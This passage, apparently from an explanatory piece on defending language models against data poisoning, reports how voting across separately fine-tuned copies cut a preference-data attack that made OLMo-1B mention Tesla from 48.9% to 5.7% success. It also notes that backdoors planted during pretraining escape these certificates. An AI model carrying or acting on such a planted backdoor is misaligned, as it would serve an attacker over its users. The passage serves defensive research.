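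Voting did better against a real attack than these worst-case figures suggest. An attack that altered 10% of the preference data to make OLMo-1B mention the company Tesla succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against the vote.

These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. The copies all start from the same pretrained model, so if poisoned web pages had already given that model a backdoor, every copy could share it. To certify pretraining against 250 poisoned documents in the same way, a developer would have to pretrain at least 500 language models on separate parts of the data.
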